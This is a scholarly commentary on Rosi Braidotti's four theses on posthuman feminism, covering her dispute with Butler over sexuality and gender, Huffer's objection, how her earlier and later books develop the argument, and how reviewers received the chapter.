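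Some queer theorists have concluded that the posthuman is a state beyond gender. Braidotti thinks this is premature, because across the world "extreme forms of polarized sexual difference are stronger than ever". She adds that politicians exploit the issue by presenting hostility to the Islamic world as a defence of women and gay people. She cites the theorist Jasbir Puar, who calls this "homonationalism". Braidotti is less careful when she calls machines "transgender" and describes transsexuality as a dominant theme of the posthuman. She uses transgender people as a figure for blurred categories and does not discuss how they live.

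Braidotti proposes to "rethink sexuality without genders". She argues that gender is a "historically contingent mechanism of capture". In her view, societies sort the many things bodies can do and feel into male and female, mostly for the benefit of the heterosexual family. She sees sexuality as a force that comes before this sorting and exceeds it. She appeals to Freud, who held that infants take pleasure in many parts of the body and have no reproductive aim. She reads his "polymorphous perverse" as describing something playful that adults never wholly lose. She also wants feminists to look again at women's power to bear children, a subject she thinks they have neglected.

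In *Feminist Philosophy*, Braidotti gives the love affair between Virginia Woolf and Vita Sackville-West as a human example. She argues that because both were women, they could not rely on the contrast between masculine and feminine, and each became more distinct to the other. The relationship, which she calls "post-gender but not beyond sex", produced books, friendships and political projects. The example shows that gender explains rather little about this particular affair, but it cannot show that sexuality exists before gender, since both women had grown up with definite ideas of how an English lady should behave.

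### Allies who disagree

Braidotti says that all vital materialist feminists agree about sexuality, and she names Elizabeth Grosz, who writes of "a thousand tiny sexes", Claire Colebrook, who speaks of a passive queer vitalism, and Luciana Parisi. Parisi builds on the biologist Lynn Margulis's work on endosymbiosis, the process by which one microbe came to live inside another and formed a more complex cell. Bacteria also pass genes to their neighbours, so there can be sex of a kind without reproduction or two sexes. Braidotti values this because it means that difference comes from matter's own changes rather than from a fixed essence of male and female.

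Braidotti also draws on Karen Barad's "agential realism", in which neither matter nor culture comes first. On this view, scholars should study how the two interact and how the boundary between them arises.

Grosz agrees with the others less than Braidotti suggests. Huffer (2015), in *Foucault’s Fossils*, quotes Grosz's more recent books, in which sexual difference is "an ineliminable characteristic of life" and being divides into "two irreducibly different types". Grosz contrasts this with bacteria, which she thinks merely reproduce the same thing endlessly. Her view is nearly the opposite of Parisi's. It also resembles a position that Braidotti explicitly leaves behind in the Italian version, where she says Irigaray tied the creative force of the feminine too tightly to actual women. Braidotti grants that this tie has short-term political advantages but says one cannot both keep it and move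 beyond it, and Grosz seems to have kept it.

### The dispute with Butler

Braidotti argues mainly against Judith Butler here. She accuses queer theorists in Butler's tradition of turning gender, a mechanism with a history, into "the transhistorical matrix of power", and calls this "quite simply a conceptual error". In the Italian text, she allows that constructionists correctly describe the narrow identities people end up with, but says they miss the deeper structure of sexuality from which those identities are made.

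The word "matrix" comes from Butler's *Gender Trouble* (1990), where the "heterosexual matrix" is the set of assumptions by which people expect a body to have one sex, a gender that matches it, and a desire for the opposite sex. Butler's central claim is that gender consists of acts that people repeat under social pressure until it looks like a natural fact. Since gender exists only through repetition, people can repeat it differently, and it can change. Butler therefore did not present gender as timeless, and criticised feminists who believed in a universal patriarchy for ignoring how differently gender works in different cultures.

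Still, Braidotti's charge has some basis. Butler took much of her account of the matrix from anthropologists and psychoanalysts who thought in terms of universal laws. In a 1994 interview with Peter Osborne and Lynne Segal, she acknowledged that the matrix had become too total, and said that she had switched to "heterosexual hegemony" in *Bodies That Matter* (1993) because a hegemony is open to change. Braidotti cites only the earlier book. In *Bodies That Matter*, Butler claims that norms, over time, give bodies the boundaries and fixed features that people then take for granted. She does not hold that bodies are made of words, although Assiter and Binetti (2020), who are critical of her, say that she equates performativity with "the power of discourse to produce bodies".

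Braidotti and Butler both think that gender is historical and could be different, but they disagree about whether there is a sexuality underneath it. Butler had argued against the idea of such a sexuality in *Gender Trouble*, well before Braidotti wrote the chapter. Butler thought Foucault had contradicted himself by teaching that power produces sexuality and does not merely repress it, yet describing the nineteenth-century hermaphrodite Herculine Barbin as if she had enjoyed pleasures that no law had shaped. Butler was equally doubtful of those who looked to an original "polymorphous" sexuality for liberation, because people can only describe what came before the law in terms they have learned under it.

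Discussing more recent feminist theory in *Return to the Repressive*, Goldgaber (2018) recalls Foucault's argument that power helps to constitute the body as well as acting on it from outside. Braidotti accepts this in principle. She distinguishes power that confines from power that enables, and says that sexuality and gender together produce functioning members of society. But she also writes that the gender system "literally steals all other possible bodies from us", which suggests that those bodies existed before gender took them away.

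Braidotti's best evidence that sexuality comes before gender is that animals were mating long before any society had ideas about men and women. This shows that sex is older than gender in the history of life. It doesn't show that each person has some sexuality that gender has not yet shaped, because every human being whose desires anyone has studied grew up in some society. Braidotti would need a reason to think that the older sexuality survives intact in people. Without one, Butler's explanation that new forms of desire come from varying existing ones fits the same cases and assumes less.

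Butler's approach also has a practical advantage. Sara Ahmed, a feminist theorist quoted in *After the “Speculative Turn”*, says feminists need to explain "how particular forms become norms over time", and Butler's account of repetition offers such an explanation. Braidotti's term "capture" mostly names what needs explaining, unless she can say who does the capturing and how. But Butler says little about hormones, pregnancy or the sexual lives of other species, and Braidotti is right that feminists need a theory that can include them.

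### Huffer's objection: "life" has a history too

In an essay that also appears in *Anthropocene Feminism*, Lynne Huffer applies Foucault's argument about sex to life. Foucault called sex an "artificial unity" because people grouped organs, pleasures and behaviour together, then treated the group as the hidden cause of them all. Huffer suspects that feminists now do the same with "life itself", treating it as a permanent substance on which to build an ethics, although it became an object of knowledge and government at a particular time. She finds it telling that they celebrate life during a mass extinction. She proposes starting instead with fossils, which she reads as nature's archive of the dead.

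Huffer's main target is Grosz. Huffer's opening survey of feminists who have returned to nature also includes Barad, Alaimo and the Spinoza scholar Hasana Sharp, but not Braidotti. Huffer makes the same complaint about Butler, whose later ethics also appeals to life, so she is not simply taking Butler's side.

The objection applies to Braidotti whether or not Huffer had her in mind, but she can answer part of it. A concept with a recent history can still refer to something old, as "oxygen" does. Braidotti also acknowledges that her concept is not timeless, saying in the interview that the "thinkability of zoe has to do with the new situation that we're in", by which she means, among other things, genetics and the manufacture of living things.

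That answer raises another problem, because Braidotti values zoe for the same features that she says investors value in living matter. In *The Posthuman*, she calls these its "immanent vital qualities and self-organizing capacity". Huffer's concern about biopolitics is that anyone who bases an ethics on life may be borrowing the picture of life that makes it so easy to manage and sell. Braidotti knows that the market adopted this view first, which is why she calls its postanthropocentrism opportunistic. But if she and the seed company admire the same thing in a soybean, she needs other grounds for opposing the company.

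## What did the chapter add to Braidotti's work, and how was it received?

Braidotti had made most of the chapter's arguments before, often in the same words. In her 2017 review of the collection, Sandilands quoted Braidotti on the "paradoxical and rather opportunistic form of postanthropocentrism" that she sees in market forces, a sentence Braidotti had published almost unchanged in *The Posthuman* four years earlier. The chapter's novelty therefore lies mostly in what she selected from her earlier work and in the readers she rearranged it for.

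### What came from *The Posthuman*

Thesis one condenses the first chapter of the 2013 book, where Braidotti presents antihumanism as part of postwar history and partly as her own history. She places herself among the baby-boomers and writes that she is "none too fond of Humanism". Fascists had driven Marxism and psychoanalysis out of much of continental Europe. Communists came out of the war with the prestige of the resistance, and the radicals of 1968 then turned against both Communist and liberal humanism. Feminism is one of several movements in her account.

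In the 2017 chapter, Braidotti keeps the remarks on Foucault and Marxism, drops nearly all of the history, and starts with the campaign for women's emancipation. This suits a chapter for feminists, but it makes her antihumanism harder to understand. A reader who does not know that the Soviet Union also claimed to be humanist may wonder why anyone would object to the word.

The other three theses come from the book's second chapter. For thesis two, Braidotti reuses a passage about the nonhuman beings who enter politics once humans lose their central place, adding cells and bacteria to a list that already ranged from animals and insects to the cosmos. Thesis three is the closest to a reprint. Both texts include the four converging technologies, Clough on data, Cooper on surplus life and the "unsentimental" response to the market, although in 2013 Braidotti called the technologies "the four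 horsemen of the posthuman apocalypse".

She also leaves out the book's examples. *The Posthuman* opens with four, including mad cow disease, which broke out after farmers fed grass-eating cattle the remains of other animals, including cattle. This industrial practice illustrates thesis three better than anything in the chapter.

Braidotti changed thesis four, on sexuality, the most. In 2013 it took up a few pages of a section on difference, which already included most of her memorable lines on the subject, such as the charge of "conceptual error" against queer theorists. But there she says only that sexuality is "capable of deterritorializing gender identity", meaning that it can loosen gender identity's hold. In 2017 she adds that sexuality comes before gender, as a force that is always already present. Butler's arguments damage this claim most, so the 2013 version is easier to defend.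 Someone can think that desire regularly upsets people's ideas of how men and women should behave without believing that sexuality existed before all such ideas.

The larger change is in purpose. In the introduction to *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti asks what the posthuman is, where it leaves humanity, how it produces its own kinds of inhumanity, and how it affects the humanities as academic subjects. None of these questions is about women or feminism. In the 2017 chapter, she asks how feminists can connect the decline of anthropocentrism with social justice, and she brings her four theses together to answer. She had already used the word "Anthropocene" in 2013, and had already written the lines about a community whose members recognise that they depend on others, most of them not human in form.

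### An earlier attempt to join the claims

Even the chapter's combination of posthumanism with theories that move away from anthropocentrism had a precedent. In "Feminist Philosophy", the essay that uses Woolf and Sackville-West as an example, Braidotti writes that feminist philosophers are finding a course between the two, which together lead them to reconsider the priority of sexuality and the distinction between sex and gender. She also uses zoe for nonhuman life, so all four theses appear there in outline. The essay dates from 2007 at the earliest, since it cites a book Barad published that year, and Braidotti published a chapter with the same title in 2009.

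The essay gives a clearer reason for dropping the sex/gender distinction than the 2017 chapter does. Many English-speaking feminists used "sex" for the body and "gender" for what society makes of it. Braidotti says monism, the view that there is only one kind of matter, makes this distinction redundant. If nature and culture form a continuum, nobody can say where the body stops and society's contribution starts. But this argument fits poorly with the later claim that sexuality comes first and gender captures it afterwards, because a monist should find that order as suspicious as the old distinction.

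In the earlier essay, Braidotti mentions globalisation, war and biotechnology, but not climate change or the Anthropocene. The 2017 chapter restated her existing programme in response to the Anthropocene, as four numbered claims that others could cite or dispute.

### Older sources

Braidotti was writing about zoe before the 2017 chapter. She took *Affirming the Affirmative*, an essay for the online journal *Rhizomes*, from her then-forthcoming book *Transpositions* (2006). In it she calls for "bio-centred egalitarianism", which by 2013 had become "zoe-centred egalitarianism". The later term is better, because she uses bios to mean human life. She also says in the essay that zoe "is not neutral", since differences of sex and race run through it. The essay already contains the list of traits that make up universal "Man" and the statement that "we" are in this together, both of which reappear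 in the 2017 chapter.

In *Metamorphoses* (2002), Braidotti defended Irigaray's idea of sexual difference, which holds that being a woman is a way of living and thinking in its own right, not a departure from a male standard. In the *Rhizomes* essay, she compares this position with those of other feminists. Irigaray sees sexual difference as the horizon of feminist theory, Grosz sees it as the theory's precondition, and Braidotti sees it as a "negotiable, transversal, affective space". Colebrook thinks it is no longer a problem, and Parisi thinks it is "not even a problem". Braidotti complains that Colebrook reaches no convincing conclusion and that Parisi presents as new a point Lacanian psychoanalysts made about fifty years earlier.

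By 2017 Braidotti was reporting that the vital materialists, including Grosz, Colebrook and Parisi, all agree about sexuality. The older essay is a much better guide to the field. She could reply that they disagree only about sexual difference, but she doesn't explain how that is distinct from sexuality. She evidently knew where these writers differed, and explaining this would have helped newcomers to the field.

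### "A thousand little sexes"

The *Rhizomes* essay seems to contradict the chapter directly on one point. In 2017 Braidotti cites Grosz's phrase "a thousand tiny sexes" with approval, but in the earlier essay she mocked "a thousand little sexes", each with its own club, music, clothes and drugs, as one more variation on consumerism.

The phrase comes from Deleuze and Guattari's *A Thousand Plateaus*, where it refers to the many forces and relations at work in a single person's desire. Grosz used it as the title of a 1994 essay. In *Rhizomes*, Braidotti was responding to Donald Morton's essay "Birth of the Cyberqueer" rather than to Grosz. As she reads him, Morton takes Deleuze and Guattari's machines to stand for a sexuality in which everything is permitted. She objects that companies readily sell a separate lifestyle to every sexual identity, so adding identities doesn't change the system.

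Her objection depends on Deleuze's distinction between quantitative and qualitative difference. A shop that stocks forty kinds of jeans instead of four makes only a quantitative change. A qualitative change would alter what people can do and how they relate to others. Grosz's phrase describes a qualitative difference. In the same part of the 2017 chapter, Braidotti says that feminists should unsettle identities rather than invent rival ones, and she still warns against trusting the blurring of categories under capitalism. So she did not change her mind, since the catalogue of identities she attacked in the essay is different from the variety within each body that she praised in the chapter.

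Braidotti's tone did change. In the essay she says that multiple queer identities "fit in perfectly" with the logic of consumption, and she dismisses the celebration of "global queerification" as naive. In 2017 she draws on queer studies of science and names Alaimo and Eva Hayward as allies. She later subtitled the sixth chapter of *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) "A Thousand Little Sexes", reusing an adjective from her own earlier mockery.

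The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Woolf and Sackville-West, Braidotti's model of a love that creates something new, also had a social set and a publishing house, and Sackville-West was known for wearing breeches. A club with its own music may do as much for a teenager who had thought nobody else was like him. Braidotti would presumably ask whether the club increases what he can do, and it often does, even when someone profits from it.

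### From four theses to a book

*Posthuman Feminism* develops the chapter's argument at greater length. In its acknowledgements, Braidotti lists three earlier publications whose material she reused: the 2017 chapter, a 2016 contribution to the *Oxford Handbook of Feminist Theory*, and the *Posthuman Glossary* (2018), which she co-edited and where some earlier drafts appeared. Utrecht University's list of her work also includes a 2021 chapter, "Posthuman Feminism and Gender Methodology", which came between the 2017 chapter and the book.

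Three of the theses clearly become chapters in the later book. Thesis one becomes the first chapter, where Braidotti restores the "(Only)" to the heading. She gives liberal, socialist and Black feminists a section each, and argues that feminists should criticize humanism without rejecting it entirely. Thesis two becomes the third chapter, "Decentring Anthropos: Ecofeminism Revisited", and thesis four becomes the sixth, "Sexuality Beyond Gender", in which Woolf appears again. Braidotti also expands the 2017 footnote on transhumanism into a section called "The Transhumanist Delusion". The last chapter, on science fiction and other speculative writing, has no counterpart among the theses.

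Thesis three has no chapter of its own. Braidotti discusses zoe together with animal rights in the third chapter, and Spinoza and the nature of matter in the fourth. In the fifth she describes human bodies as a combination of zoe (animal life), "geo" (the planet it depends on) and "techno" (technology). Zoe, the ruling principle in the 2017 chapter, is now one of three terms. This looks like an improvement, because zoe no longer has to cover Guattari's machines as well as living things, and a separate term for technology lets her ask what it does to life.

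She also revises her account of current changes. In 2017 Braidotti says that climate change and information technology sped up the move away from anthropocentrism. In 2022 she describes three changes, and puts growing social injustice first. She calls their combination the "posthuman convergence", which recurs in the title of a later book, *Posthuman Convergences*. Her main example is the Covid pandemic, during which she was writing. She blames the pandemic on human interference with other species, notes that it killed poor people and minorities disproportionately, and points out that people responded by relying even more on technology.

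### Reviews of the collection

Sandilands reviewed the whole collection for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* and gave Braidotti one sentence. Sandilands reads the chapter as saying that feminists who embrace nonhuman life may resist capitalism but cannot separate themselves from it, because investors now put money into the same forms of life. This reading goes further than Braidotti does and in effect credits her with Huffer's objection. Braidotti offers equality among species as her answer to the market, and she never says that this answer shares the market's assumptions.

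Her main criticism is that the volume lacks "sustained engagement" with Indigenous thinkers, postcolonial thinkers and people of colour, an absence she finds "pretty stunning". She makes exceptions for a few contributors, among them Hird and Zahara. She recommends the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Europeans mistook Western "Man", one of several "genres" of the human, for humanity itself.

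This criticism is partly unfair when applied to Braidotti's chapter. Braidotti cites Fanon, Césaire, Said, Gayatri Spivak, Gilroy, Mbembe, Crenshaw, bell hooks and Patricia Hill Collins, and her first thesis depends on some of them. But she does not cite Wynter, who had been writing for decades about the same "Man" she attacks. She mentions Indigenous studies only as a field and names no Indigenous thinker. In her conclusion she welcomes the field's meeting with the environmental humanities, citing Graham Huggan, Helen Tiffin and Rob Nixon, all scholars of postcolonial literature.

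Sandilands also complained specifically about how Braidotti treats the politics and economics of life, and there her complaint is stronger. Braidotti draws on most of the writers on that list in thesis one. In thesis three, where she describes how capitalists came to trade in living things, she puts Mbembe in a footnote and does not mention slavery. Yet Atlantic slave traders priced human bodies by age and strength, insurers covered them as cargo, and owners claimed the children of enslaved women as property. A reader who starts from that history will doubt that investors needed biotechnology to treat human life as capital.

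Braidotti partly fills the gap in 2022, whether or not she had the review in mind. She includes sections on Black humanism, environmental racism and the "Indigenous Critique of Anthropos", and treats Indigenous feminists as forerunners of the whole move away from anthropocentrism.

*Richard Grusin (editor), Anthropocene Feminism* (2018), published in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, reviews the collection as a whole, as Giannuzzi does. Its three references are to Haraway, Sandilands's review, and an essay by Cary Wolfe on Maturana and Varela. It cites none of Braidotti's books.

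### The encyclopedia entry and Susen

Scholars at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland stayed closer to the chapter in their 2018 entry on feminism for Critical Posthumanism. They open with thesis one, quote Braidotti on equality, and cite her for the view that feminists' rejection of Eurocentrism makes feminism "antihumanist, or, indeed, posthumanist". They treat the chapter as an authority and raise no objections to it, but they never mention zoe and they leave out the thesis about sexuality. They also say feminist posthumanism draws attention to the "vulnerability of human existence", whereas Braidotti is wary of vulnerability as a reason for people to unite.

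Neither Sandilands nor the Jyväskylä scholars discuss the four theses one by one, and responses that do are hard to find. One likely reason is that Braidotti makes much the same argument at greater length in two books, one from before the chapter and one from after it, which give her critics more to argue with.

Susen, a sociologist, addresses this wider theory. He follows the order of *The Posthuman*, from posthumanism to the move away from anthropocentrism, and asks whether recent decades have really seen "the rise of the 'posthuman condition'". The question matters for the chapter because Braidotti presents two of the theses as recent changes, saying that Anthropos *has lost* his central place and that zoe is *now* the ruling principle. A sociologist can reasonably ask when these changes happened and how anyone would know, given that most people still eat meat and parliaments still represent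 only humans. Theses one and four depend less on such a change. A feminist could reject the Enlightenment's "Man", or hold that gender never contains all of sexuality, even if the human condition had not changed since Wollstonecraft's day.
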